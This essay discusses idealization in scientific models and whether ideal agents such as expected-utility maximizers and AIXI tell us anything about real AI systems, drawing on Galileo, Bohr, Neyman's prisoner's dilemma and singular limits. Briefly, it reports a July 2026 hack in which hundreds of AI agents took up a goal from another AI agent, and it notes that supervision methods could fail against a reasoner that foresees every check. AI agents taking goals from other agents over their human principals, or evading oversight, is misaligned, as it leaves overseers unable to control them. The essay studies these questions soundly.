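# Idealization in scientific models, and when ideal-agent models of AI inform or mislead

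## What an idealized model is, and which ideal agents stand in for AI

An idealized model is a simplified picture of a real system that contains at least one assumption its makers know to be false. Physicists reason about planes without friction, biologists about populations of infinite size, and economists about buyers who know everything. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Models and Fictions in Science*, sees a philosophical puzzle in this, because scientists aim to understand the actual world but give much of their attention to things they know are not in it. Many of AI researchers' arguments about advanced systems also concern an imaginary agent, one that never contradicts itself, calculates without limit and always picks the best available action. How much this agent can teach us about the systems companies build is a question for both philosophy of science and computer science.

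The frictionless plane comes from Galileo, who used it in *Two New Sciences* (1638) to work out how a body moves down a slope. In modern notation, the body accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall (about 9.8 m/s²) and θ is the angle of the slope. On a 30-degree slope, that gives 4.9 m/s². With friction, the formula becomes g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where the coefficient μ measures how strongly the two surfaces grip each other. The acceleration is then about 4.8 m/s² if μ is 0.01, and about 4.5 if μ is 0.05. Every real slope has some friction, so the frictionless answer is always wrong, but the error shrinks as the friction does. The answer fails altogether only when the surface is rough enough to hold the body still, which at this angle takes a μ of about 0.58.

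A deliberate false assumption of this kind is an idealization. Abstraction means leaving a feature out of a description without saying anything false about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a model that specifies each planet's position over time and omits all the planets' other properties. The same model usually also contains idealizations, because astronomers treat the planets as perfect spheres. Levy's *Idealization and abstraction* makes a similar distinction. Others count some false descriptions as abstractions, such as those that neglect a factor that makes a causal difference. Weisberg (2007) reviewed thirty years of the literature in *Three Kinds of Idealization* and saw little sign of agreement on what idealization is.

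The dispute matters in practice to anyone who models a decision-maker. Suppose a model leaves out how long an agent takes to think. If the model only describes which option is best, it contains nothing false. But if someone uses it to predict which option a real agent will choose, the omission becomes an assumption that thinking time does not affect the choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Norton distinguishes idealization from approximation. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, as when we say that a pendulum on the wall has a period of roughly two seconds. An idealization is a second system that stands for the real one, such as a point mass on a weightless string. Ideal agents are idealizations in this sense, and someone has to show which of their properties real AI systems share.

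### Two gambles

Gamble A pays $100 with probability 0.5, gamble B pays $49 with probability 0.8, and both otherwise pay nothing. On average A pays $50 and B pays $39.20, so someone who cares only about average winnings takes A. But most people get less out of the second fifty dollars than out of the first. Economists express this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. If utility is the square root of the money, A's prize is worth 10 and B's is worth 7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected utility of 5 for A and 5.6 for B, so the agent takes B.

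John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices fit this pattern. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains their theorem to mathematicians new to the field. The theorem has four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse its preferences (continuity). If both gambles are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion, its preference between them does not change (independence). An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The theorem describes only the agent's choices, not what goes on inside it. This kind of consistency, in beliefs as well as in preferences, is usually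 called coherence.

The probability of one half in gamble A depends on what the agent believes about the gamble. Suppose A is a slot machine, and the agent knows only that such machines come in two makes, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20% of the time. The probabilities the agent gives to the two makes before it has any evidence are its prior. If it considers them equally likely, the chance of a payout is one half. Now the agent watches the machine pay out once. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, raises the probability of the high-paying make from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of another payout rises to 0.68 and the expected utility of A to 6.8, which is more than B offers.

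If the agent can learn about the machine only by playing it, it needs a policy, which is a rule that gives its action in each situation. For three plays, with the utilities added up, the best policy is to start with A, the gamble that looks worse, and switch to B for good after the first loss. Its expected total is about 17.5, compared with 16.8 for playing B all three times, because the agent can use what it learns from the first play to choose the later ones.

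Regret is how much worse an agent scores than the best possible policy. If the machine is the high-paying make, A is worth 8 a play, and an agent that plays B three times has an expected regret of 7.2. This standard is severe, because only someone who already knew the make could count on meeting it. Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist who developed the idea of bounded rationality, argued that one must judge a decision relative to the limits the agent faced when making it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this to AI agents, saying that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and what it can do. By that test, an agent with one play and no evidence behaves correctly in choosing B, whichever make the machine is.

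Most formal work on AI represents problems like this as Markov decision processes. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the partially observable version, the agent sees only part of the state. *Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its environment is patches of floor and obstacles, its observations are bumps against a wall, and its actions are turns of its left and right wheels. Adding a reward for each patch it cleans completes the decision process.

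### The ideal agents

Three ideal agents recur in arguments about AI. The expected-utility maximizer has a utility function and a probability for every outcome, and it always takes the option with the highest expected utility. The optimal policy of a decision process is a rule that no other rule beats on expected reward. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a universal agent because it needs no prior knowledge of the kind of world it is in. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward under that prior.

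Nobody believes a real machine satisfies the assumptions behind these agents, one of which is unlimited computation. In the slot-machine problem, each play can go three ways (A pays, A does not pay, or the agent plays B), so a brute-force search covers 27 sequences for three plays and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty. This problem has shortcuts that avoid the search, but problems with many hidden facts generally do not. Levine calls the assumption a serious drawback of the classical picture, because exact Bayesian updating takes a lot of computation and the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially.

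The ideal agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Coherent probabilities assign 1 to every provable statement, so the agent is never in doubt about whether some 300-digit number is prime, or what another program will do once the agent has read its code. Faster hardware brings a real system closer to this ideal, but any given amount of computing leaves some theorems unproved. Levine describes a fix called logical induction. Each day, a reasoner prices arithmetical sentences as if they were stocks, while a slow process generates proofs. The prices count as good if no trader with modest computing power and bounded risk can make unlimited profit from them. The reasoner can then hold a sensible degree of confidence in a sentence well before it is proved.

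Preferences are consistent if they meet the four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Richens and colleagues (2025) write in *General agents contain world models* that current agents do not meet such conditions, and they define a bounded agent without them. It has two parameters, a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n, which is roughly the number of sub-goals the agent can string together. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If an optimal policy reaches a goal 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, the bounded agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. The definition allows an agent to be clumsy and inconsistent, but it still uses the optimal agent as the standard.

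Another idealization is that an agent's goal stays fixed. Flint shows how heavily inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's values from its behaviour, relies on this assumption. Engineers who use these methods search for one value function that explains all the observed actions, because far too many explanations would fit if the function could change freely from one step to the next. But people's values do change, children's most of all, and a system built on a fixed goal may project someone's present values onto a future in which that person no longer holds them.

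The last assumption is that a boundary separates the agent from the world, and that only observations cross it inward and only actions cross it outward. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves this boundary out, which is an abstraction. The decision process and AIXI both include it, which is an idealization for any machine, because the computer running the agent is part of the same world as everything else. Flint draws here on *Embedded Agency*, a series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who identify four ways a real agent differs from the idealized one. A real agent has no predefined channels for input and output. It is too small to contain a full model of the world that contains it. Its actions may change the agent itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings.

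A language-model agent, which can write software or browse the web for a user, departs from the ideal on all of these points. Its developers first train a neural network to predict the next word or word-fragment in a vast amount of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, often to keep to a certain character, and to solve mathematical and coding problems whose answers a program can check. No one writes down a utility function for the finished system at any stage. The later stages do use a numerical reward, but Levine points out that an agent often does not adopt its training reward as its goal, especially in settings unlike its training. Many of its goals come from text it is given, which can come from any source. In the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that, by Levine's account,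 came from another AI agent and not from a human. AI agents also succeed less often as tasks get longer. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled human about sixteen hours. An optimal policy would not do worse on longer tasks unless those tasks left more to chance.

### Does the argument weaken or turn around?

Some idealized models stay approximately right when their assumptions are slightly false. A body on a slightly rough slope, for example, accelerates only a little less than it would on a frictionless one. If ideal agents work the same way, an argument about a perfect maximizer holds almost as well for a nearly perfect one and less well for a clumsy one. But this isn't guaranteed. Physicists know of cases, such as phase transitions, in which a system at the ideal limit behaves unlike the systems that approach it.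 So for each conclusion about AI drawn from an ideal agent, we have to ask whether it weakens gradually as truer assumptions replace the false ones, or reverses at some point.

The hopeful view is common in agent foundations, the field that studies, conceptually and formally, what agency and intelligent behaviour are. On this view, the present models of agency are crude because the mathematics is young. The view rests on a comparison with Newtonian mechanics, which students first learn through smooth surfaces and tidy orbits but which, in its more developed forms, can also handle real machines. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott, 2023) supports the view with the historical argument that planetary motion and low-friction planes were parts of the world that people could understand with the tools they had, and that knowledge spread outwards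 from there.

The comparison with Galileo is imperfect because he could roll a ball down a smooth board and find his law nearly right, whereas nobody has a nearly unlimited computer on which to try AIXI. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends working without experiments, arguing that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, but concedes that the field is still unsure which mathematical objects to study. Galileo at least knew he was studying distances and times. MacDermott wants more people to do this research, but thinks the existing formalisms of agency are not much use for understanding or averting the threats that motivate it. He is optimistic about formalisms that nobody has written yet, largely because people have spent so few hours looking for them.

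Flint is sceptical of the agent model itself, though he calls it exceptionally powerful. One of his worries is that people who picture a future AI as an agent with an unchanging decision procedure will tend to build one. They will then believe that they must solve many philosophical and technical problems before a single moment of handing over control, and will overlook designs that involve no such moment. He does not think the model can be fixed by letting every part of the policy change as the agent acts and observes. He argues that the basic theorems of reinforcement learning would then stop working, as would the basic conclusions of the rational-actor model in economics.

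He states this without a derivation, and a conclusion may still be true after its proof fails. In a footnote on inverse reinforcement learning, he writes that the method fails if values can change arbitrarily from step to step, but could perhaps work if there were some limit on how fast they change.

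## Simplifying first and restoring the details later

Scientists can test whether a false assumption matters by replacing it with a truer one and seeing what changes. Philosophers of science call this de-idealization, and it can be partial or complete. Whether a model needs it depends on why its makers idealized, and Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* sorts idealizations by those reasons. Galilean idealization makes a problem simple enough to solve, and scientists expect to remove the distortions as their methods improve. Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causes of a pattern, on the view that restoring the rest would not improve the explanation. In multiple-models idealization, scientists build several incompatible models of one thing and do not expect any of them to replace the others. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each kind has its own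 justification, so a defence of one does not apply to the others.

Researchers who study agents with unlimited computing power usually intend to add the limits later. This makes their idealization Galilean, so its justification depends on the prospects for de-idealization.

### The Bohr atom

The philosopher Ernan McMullin described Galilean idealization in a 1985 paper of that name. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, by the philosopher Collin Rice, McMullin held that scientists may use a false assumption to make calculation easier as long as they can, at least in principle, replace it as the science progresses. McMullin also thought that successful replacement is evidence of truth. Schindler's *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style* explains the reasoning using Newton's work on the planets. Newton first treated the sun as infinitely heavy, and so immovable,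 and later let the sun and planets move around a common centre of gravity. The theory itself called for this correction, since it implied that the planets pull on the sun, so the change was not a patch to save the theory from awkward data. McMullin argued that if corrections of this sort keep bringing a model closer to observation, the original model must have been roughly right about the structure of what it describes.

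His main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which one electron circles a stationary nucleus. The electron keeps to certain allowed orbits, obeys Newton's mechanics, and gives off no radiation while it stays in an orbit. Physicists knew at the time that this could not be strictly accurate, if only because classical theory says that an accelerating charge radiates. But the model's value for the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, agreed with measurement to three figures.

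A nucleus that never moves is in effect infinitely heavy. Hydrogen's nucleus is actually about 1,836 times as heavy as its electron, and the two circle a common centre. Allowing for this lowers the predicted constant by about 0.05%. A helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as hydrogen's, so it moves less and needs a smaller correction. For a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons, the corrected model gives a constant 4.0016 times that of hydrogen, while the uncorrected model gives exactly 4. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler had found 4.0016 and raised it as an objection to Bohr.

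In 1916, Arnold Sommerfeld removed another false assumption from Bohr's model, that relativity can be ignored. The electron in the lowest orbit moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, fast enough for relativity to have a small effect. Sommerfeld calculated relativistic elliptical orbits and found that Bohr's energy levels split into several closely spaced levels. This accounted for the fine structure of hydrogen, the narrow groups of lines that appear where Bohr's model predicts a single line. At speeds far below that of light, Sommerfeld's theory reduces to Bohr's. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, take this to show that Bohr's results did not depend essentially on ignoring relativity.

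Schindler nevertheless concludes that the case does not support McMullin's inference to truth, and later physics gives one reason to agree. The electron does not travel along an orbit, and it has spin, a property Sommerfeld's theory lacked. Physicists now derive the fine structure from entirely different foundations but arrive at the same formula. So a series of sensible corrections to a mistaken picture led to the right formula. Physicists still gave up the picture because it kept disagreeing with other experiments, however they refined it.

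Each correction measured the error from only one assumption. Sommerfeld's showed that neglecting relativity caused little error in Bohr's model, but it did not test whether electrons move in orbits. Similarly, even if someone showed that a conclusion about a perfect maximizer holds when its computing power is finite, the conclusion could still be wrong about real systems, because the model also assumes a fixed goal and a sharp boundary between the agent and the world.

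### Why the details do not simply go back in

The word "restore" suggests that the details were there at the start. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, think this picture has misled philosophers. Economists, who supply most of their examples, tend to start from a simple model and build up from it, so there is no fuller version to restore. Adding a cause often means reworking the model, because the new cause changes how the others work, and several influences that are negligible one at a time may matter together. The model may also need new mathematics. One standard model of saving has two generations, workers and pensioners, and adding children makes it harder to handle. An abstract concept such as utility needs definite content before anyone can measure it, so health economists turn it into quality-adjusted life years. A model fitted to one place may fail in another, as often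 happens with field experiments on poverty.

Knuuttila and Morgan's example of rational economic man bears directly on ideal agents. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight gave this imaginary person perfect knowledge and foresight. The obvious way to make him more realistic is to restore his ignorance of the future, but it is unclear what to restore, because Knight distinguished risk, where one can write down the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Knight also came to see his perfectly informed man as a kind of slot machine, without intelligence or the power to reason. Knuuttila and Morgan point out that a realistic version would need both, and that supplying them is a considerable problem in artificial intelligence.

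Something similar is true of unlimited computation. An agent that can calculate everything at once never has to decide what to think about or when to stop. To make the agent finite, a modeller has to add an account of how it makes those decisions, and nothing in the ideal model indicates what that account should be. Friction on a slope is much easier to add, since it takes only one more term in the formula for a smooth slope.

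Luo and Chua discuss two other critics, who doubt that scientists need to restore the details. Angela Potochnik argued in 2017 that idealizations are rampant and unchecked. In her view, scientists leave some of them in place permanently because greater accuracy is not their aim, and they seldom show that everything they left out was unimportant. Rice argues that a model's false assumptions can be so entangled that nobody can isolate one and correct it, and that idealizations themselves contribute to explanations.

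Luo and Chua reply that these objections hold de-idealization to an unreasonable standard. The objections require comparing a model with a complete description of reality, which nobody has, so no model could pass. Physicists instead compare an idealized model with a less idealized one, which can contain falsehoods of its own, for a particular purpose and within a particular range of conditions.

The simplest way to restore a detail is available when the false assumption corresponds to a number that one can vary. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation adds one constant for their volume and another for their attraction, and it becomes the ideal gas law when both are zero. For one mole of nitrogen (28 grams) at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures less than 0.1% apart. If the same gas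 is squeezed into a tenth of a litre, they differ by about 8%. Comparing the two equations shows where the ideal law is safe to use.

Often there is no such number to vary, or the results jump instead of converging as it changes. Physicists then look for the same feature in models with other assumptions. The earliest models of black holes were perfectly symmetrical, and many physicists suspected that the singularity inside, where the theory breaks down, was a product of the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. A third method is to compare successive versions of a model with measurements and check whether the errors shrink. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rotation of the moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut eliminated the discrepancy by carrying the same calculation to a higher order of approximation.

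Luo and Chua are right that partial checks are worth having, though all their successes come from physics, where there was always something to measure. Researchers can compare an ideal-agent model with existing AI systems, but not yet with the far more capable ones that the arguments are about. Checking the model against present systems is therefore more like testing the gas law at low pressure when the worry is about high pressure.

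### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Some alignment researchers, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have deliberately idealized computing power. They look first for programs that would solve a problem on an impossibly large computer, and leave the limits of real computers for later. About a decade ago, their argument was roughly as follows.

1. If we cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we cannot solve it with limited computing power.
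2. We do not know how to write a program that would be a safe and beneficial AI, even for an unlimited computer.
3. A solution for an unlimited computer shows what work a practical solution has to do.
4. So it makes sense to look for the unlimited version first.

Chess is the standard illustration. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. In arithmetic, he reasoned, each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess nothing fixes the opponent's reply. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess contains the answer to this argument. A machine can list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite because a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture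 or a pawn move. The machine can then work backwards from the final positions to find a move that guarantees the best result it can force.

No computer could carry this out, because there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games by Shannon's estimate. He therefore also described a practical version, which looks only some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting the pieces on each side. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. One was alpha-beta pruning, in which the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered.

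Chess supports the claim that a solution assuming unlimited computing power shows what work to do, since Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves and replies. It also shows why it is useful to ask for a program. A philosopher could write a formal-looking paper about an agent that picks the move of greatest "ideal goodness" without saying what determines goodness. Trying to write the program, even for an imaginary computer, would reveal the omission. But chess has exact rules for who has won. Much of the difficulty in alignment lies in saying what counts as success, and extra computing power doesn't help until someone has done that.

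Any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, so solving the practical problem also solves the unlimited version. We therefore cannot skip the unlimited problem, but this does not mean we should work on it separately or first. The case for doing so rests on the hope that confusion is easier to clear up in a simple setting.

### Players who cannot count to 100

On a fixed task, a single program with limited computing power can't do anything that an unlimited one can't, but game theory has a case where limited players can do what unlimited ones can't. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose they play 100 rounds, and both know it. In round 100, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and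 there is no later round in which to punish it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players with unlimited reasoning power therefore get 100 points each, when they could have had 300 by cooperating throughout.

In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman asked what happens if the players' memory is limited. He modeled each player as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Two states are enough for the rule "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good". To score more than 300 against this rule, a player must cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gives 301. But if the other player has always cooperated, a machine must count the rounds to identify round 100, which takes 100 states. A machine with 99 states can wait no later than round 99 to defect,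 which gives 299. So if both players have between 2 and 99 states and both follow the rule, neither gains by changing, and they cooperate throughout. Neyman also showed that players who randomize can come close to full cooperation even with far more states than there are rounds, provided the number of states is not astronomically larger.

The players cooperate because neither can count to the end, and the idealization removes that limit. A defender of the unlimited method could reply that an unlimited computer can still run a 99-state machine, so nothing has become impossible. But an unlimited player running that program has a reason to drop it before round 100, and the other player knows this.

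The claim is therefore safe when only one party gets the extra computing power and the task stays the same, but not when others who are part of the problem get it too. In alignment, those others usually include the AI that people are trying to control. A supervision method might work well in practice on a system that cannot foresee every check, yet fail against an unlimited reasoner. The idealized analysis would then wrongly imply that the problem is unsolvable. Neyman's game doesn't show that real AI agents will cooperate, because counting to 100 takes only seven bits of memory and any phone has billions.

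### Simplifying away the hard part

Defenders of the unlimited method acknowledge that idealization may remove what made the problem confusing. Their example is an AI that builds a successor and wants it to keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, it seems the AI could simply simulate the successor exactly, see everything it would do, and decide whether to approve it. But an exact simulation requires the AI to be larger than the successor, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last, which defeats the purpose. This solution avoids the real question of how an agent can trust a system whose individual actions it cannot predict.

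As a remedy, they recommend stating exactly what the easy solution left out and making it a new requirement. Here the requirement is that the agent must approve its successor on general grounds, without working out each action. Researchers then studied agents that search for logical proofs about their successors, still with unlimited time, and did not know how to make even this version work. They allowed that the new obstacle might come from the use of formal logic and might vanish for agents that reason with probabilities. A related mistake is to add a term to a formula for "all effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware" without ever saying how to calculate it. They suggest that a paper that was suspiciously easy to write is a warning sign of both mistakes.

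The remedy depends on someone noticing the omission. A wrong assumption in a program tends to show up as wrong behaviour when the program runs, but nobody can run a program that needs an impossible computer. Researchers can catch some errors by reasoning alone, as the error about the simulated successor shows, but it is hard to know how many they miss.

### Momentum or fitness?

The method also relies on the hope that AI systems will come to resemble the ideal as they become more capable. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected their particular algorithms, while modern ones just seem to a human observer to play well. In 2018 Richard Ngo, who later worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, questioned the wider version of this hope by asking whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists have exact equations for momentum and can prove things about it. Fitness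 is essential to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for it, because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and surroundings.

Ngo thought intelligence was more like biological fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. He was generally optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world, but less so about intelligence. We can often predict people by treating them as consistent agents with beliefs and goals, but Ngo worried about extending that model to minds much smarter than ours. Doing so might be like using Newtonian physics in a relativistic universe, which works well except in extreme cases, or like reasoning about outer space with the physical intuitions of cavemen.

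Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied that he too saw rationality as closer to fitness, but he did not think the research depended on the answer. Biologists value the theory of evolution even though fitness is a messy quantity, and he hoped for a comparable theory of agents. Another participant objected that people can build complicated technology only on theories that predict very precisely, and doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be that precise. Demski answered that safety does not require exact prediction. As in computer security, it can rest on an argument with a few assumptions that are each very likely. The objector responded that those assumptions would have to be true of the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory gives little confidence that they are.

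In 2020 Ngo restated his point in terms of limiting cases. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining what happens as speeds approach that of light. But Ngo doubted that biologists would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children, and he thought that "perfect fitness" does not even make sense. He suggested that perfect rationality might not make sense either. If so, he argued, it is better to study how intelligence works in the cases we have, much as people learned how voltage and current behave before they knew about electrons.

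Demski partly agreed, but objected to Ngo's counting logical induction as a study of perfect rationality. Logical induction, which assigns daily prices to unproved sentences, is meant for reasoners with limited computing power. It describes how a reasoner improves over time instead of starting from a perfect one. Demski described the wider programme as taking the ideal of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and trying to drag it down to earth. He conceded that logical induction still needs a massive amount of computation. Ngo answered that if the starting point is incoherent, dragging it down will not get very far.

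Logical induction is a real but partial de-idealization by Luo and Chua's standard. It replaces the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows, but keeps other idealizing assumptions. Unlike the van der Waals equation, it does not come with measurements of how far a real system departs from the ideal, so researchers cannot yet tell from it when the ideal is safe to use.

Ngo later wrote that his view had changed dramatically over several years and was now very close to the one he had criticized. He thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics, and he hopes for a general study of intelligent agency with game theory at its centre. When a reader asked why he had changed his mind, he pointed to other pieces he thought were related.

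## When a small departure changes little, and when it reverses the conclusion

Ngo doubted that an ideal limit such as perfect rationality could tell us much about the agents we have. To test this doubt mathematically, let e measure how far a system is from the ideal, and let C(e) be whatever we want to know about that system. For a body on a slope, e can be the friction coefficient and C(e) the acceleration. Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, warn against confusing C(0), the answer for the ideal system, with the limit value, which C(e) approaches as e gets closer to zero without reaching it. Real systems never have e = 0, so the limit value is the one that applies to them.

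A conclusion degrades gracefully if, for any tolerance we choose, every system close enough to the ideal has a C(e) that differs from C(0) by less than that tolerance. Nguyen and Frigg call this a regular limit. "Close enough" could mean extremely close, so we also need to know how quickly C(e) changes as e increases. For an object sliding down a 30-degree slope, each 0.01 increase in the coefficient of friction reduces the frictionless acceleration of 4.9 m/s² by about 0.085 m/s², which is a mild rate.

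In a singular limit, the value a quantity approaches and its value in the limiting case both exist but differ. Suppose a staircase rises one metre over a horizontal distance of one metre. The treads add up to one metre and so do the risers, so carpeting it takes two metres of carpet however many steps there are. As the steps get finer, the staircase gets closer to a smooth ramp, whose length is √2, or about 1.41 metres. Someone who buys carpet for the ramp will be about 59 centimetres short, even if the staircase has a million steps. The ramp is a good approximation for other purposes, such as estimating the area under the staircase. That area is about 0.53 square metres with 16 steps and approaches the ramp's 0.5 as the number of steps grows.

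Many conclusions are either true or false, such as "the body slides down". Such a conclusion has a threshold reversal if it is true up to some distance from the ideal and false beyond it. On the 30-degree slope, the threshold is a friction coefficient of about 0.58. The threshold does not matter if the real systems are well within it. In the extreme case, the threshold is zero and the conclusion is true only of the ideal system.

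### A falling body with a little drag

Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, considers a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a medium that resists it weakly. The drag is k times the speed, so the speed v grows at the rate g − kv. After t seconds it is

v = (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

The first term, gt, is the speed of a body falling in a vacuum, and early in the fall the other terms hardly matter.

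Suppose the drag coefficient k is 0.1 per second. After one second, the vacuum formula gives 9.8 m/s and the true speed is 9.3 m/s, so the formula is about 5% too high. After ten seconds, it gives 98 m/s when the true speed is 62 m/s. After a hundred seconds, it gives 980 m/s, ten times too much, because the real body has levelled off at its top speed, g/k, or 98 m/s. The size of the error depends on kt, so it grows even though k is constant. This makes kt a better measure of distance from the ideal than k alone. The formula stays within 5% as long as kt is below about 0.1, so with a tenth of the drag it stays that accurate for ten times as long.

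For any fixed time, the limit is regular, since a small enough k brings the formula as close as we like, but no value of k is small enough for all times. Nguyen and Frigg's example of a skier on a slope works the same way. A skier with friction coefficient μ falls behind a frictionless one by ½gμt² cos θ. On a 30-degree slope, the frictionless model is accurate to within a metre after two seconds if μ is below about 0.06, but after ten seconds only if μ is below about 0.0024.

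We can calculate these bounds because we know the formula for the less idealized system. A real skier also meets wind, bumps, and perhaps forces nobody has thought of. Nguyen and Frigg admit that nobody can prove that a real skier's path approaches the model's path as all these factors shrink. Scientists have to assume that it does, and in mechanics a long record of successful predictions supports the assumption. Models of highly capable agents have no comparable record.

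### Shapes that stretch without end

The formula v = gt is an approximation in Norton's sense, and we turn it into an idealization by imagining a second body that falls in a vacuum. This step, which Norton calls promotion, can go wrong. The usual exponential law for a growing colony of bacteria is slightly inexact because the number of bacteria is always whole, and it becomes more accurate as the colony grows. But imagining an infinitely large colony doesn't help, because the law would then reduce to "infinity equals infinity".

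Norton gives three geometric cases, each starting with a ball of radius 1. In the first, we lengthen the ball into a capsule, a cylinder with a half-ball at each end. If the cylinder has length a, the capsule's surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. The area-to-volume ratio is about 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100, and it approaches 2 as a grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.

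Next, let the ball grow equally in all directions. Its ratio of surface area to volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so the ratio approaches zero as the ball grows. But there is no infinite ball with a ratio of zero, because a sphere's surface consists of points at one distance from its centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from another. We can still say that large spheres have a ratio close to zero, but this is an approximation that doesn't refer to any ideal system.

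In the last case, we stretch the ball in one direction only, into an ever longer ellipsoid. Its volume is 4πa/3, where a is now half its length, and its surface area approaches π²a, so the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an answer about 15% too low. Stretching the ellipsoid further would not reduce the error, because an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, however long it is, while a capsule tapers only at its ends.

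The capsule and the ellipsoid approach the same ideal cylinder, but the cylinder correctly describes only the capsule. So whether an ideal system is a good guide depends on which real systems we have in mind and how they differ from it.

A sequence can also fail to converge. Norton describes a square divided into ever smaller black and white squares, as in the printing of newspaper photographs. From a distance it looks more and more like an even grey. But at some points the colour keeps changing, repeating white, white, black, black forever, so the process never arrives at a grey square.

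Agents can do the same. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins if the coins are the same, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose that players of depth 0 show heads, and that a player of any greater depth works out what an opponent one level shallower would do and plays the best reply. As depth increases, the matcher shows heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, and so on. Every finite depth gives a definite answer, but the sequence never settles, so it doesn't determine what a player who reasons to infinite depth would show. Game theorists solve matching pennies by having both players toss their coins, but these players don't reach that solution at any depth.

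Infinite systems can also behave in ways that no finite one does. Norton discusses an infinitely long row of equal masses joined by springs, which under Newton's laws can start moving from complete rest with no cause, and whose energy is then not conserved. A finite row cannot do this, because each mass needs a push from the next one along to start moving, and the last mass has no neighbour beyond it to push it. When physicists meet this behaviour, they add conditions to the infinite system to exclude it. Norton thinks they are right to let the behaviour of finite systems determine what we may believe about the infinite one.

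### Effects that vanish with the idealization

In a similar spirit, Earman proposes in *Curie's Principle and spontaneous symmetry breaking* that we should not count an effect as a genuine physical effect if it disappears when we remove the idealizations.

One of Earman's own examples, though he uses it for another purpose, shows the kind of claim the rule excludes. A bead slides without friction on an upright hoop spinning about its vertical diameter. At low speeds the bead rests stably at the bottom. Above a critical speed of √(g/R) radians per second, where R is the hoop's radius, the bottom becomes unstable and new resting places appear partway up each side. For a 10-centimetre radius, the critical speed is about 1.6 turns per second. A bead that starts at rest exactly at the bottom stays there at any speed. But at twice the critical speed, a bead that starts a billionth of a radian to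 one side leaves the bottom within about a second and a half. The claim that the bead stays at the bottom at that speed is true at e = 0 and false everywhere else, so the rule rightly excludes it.

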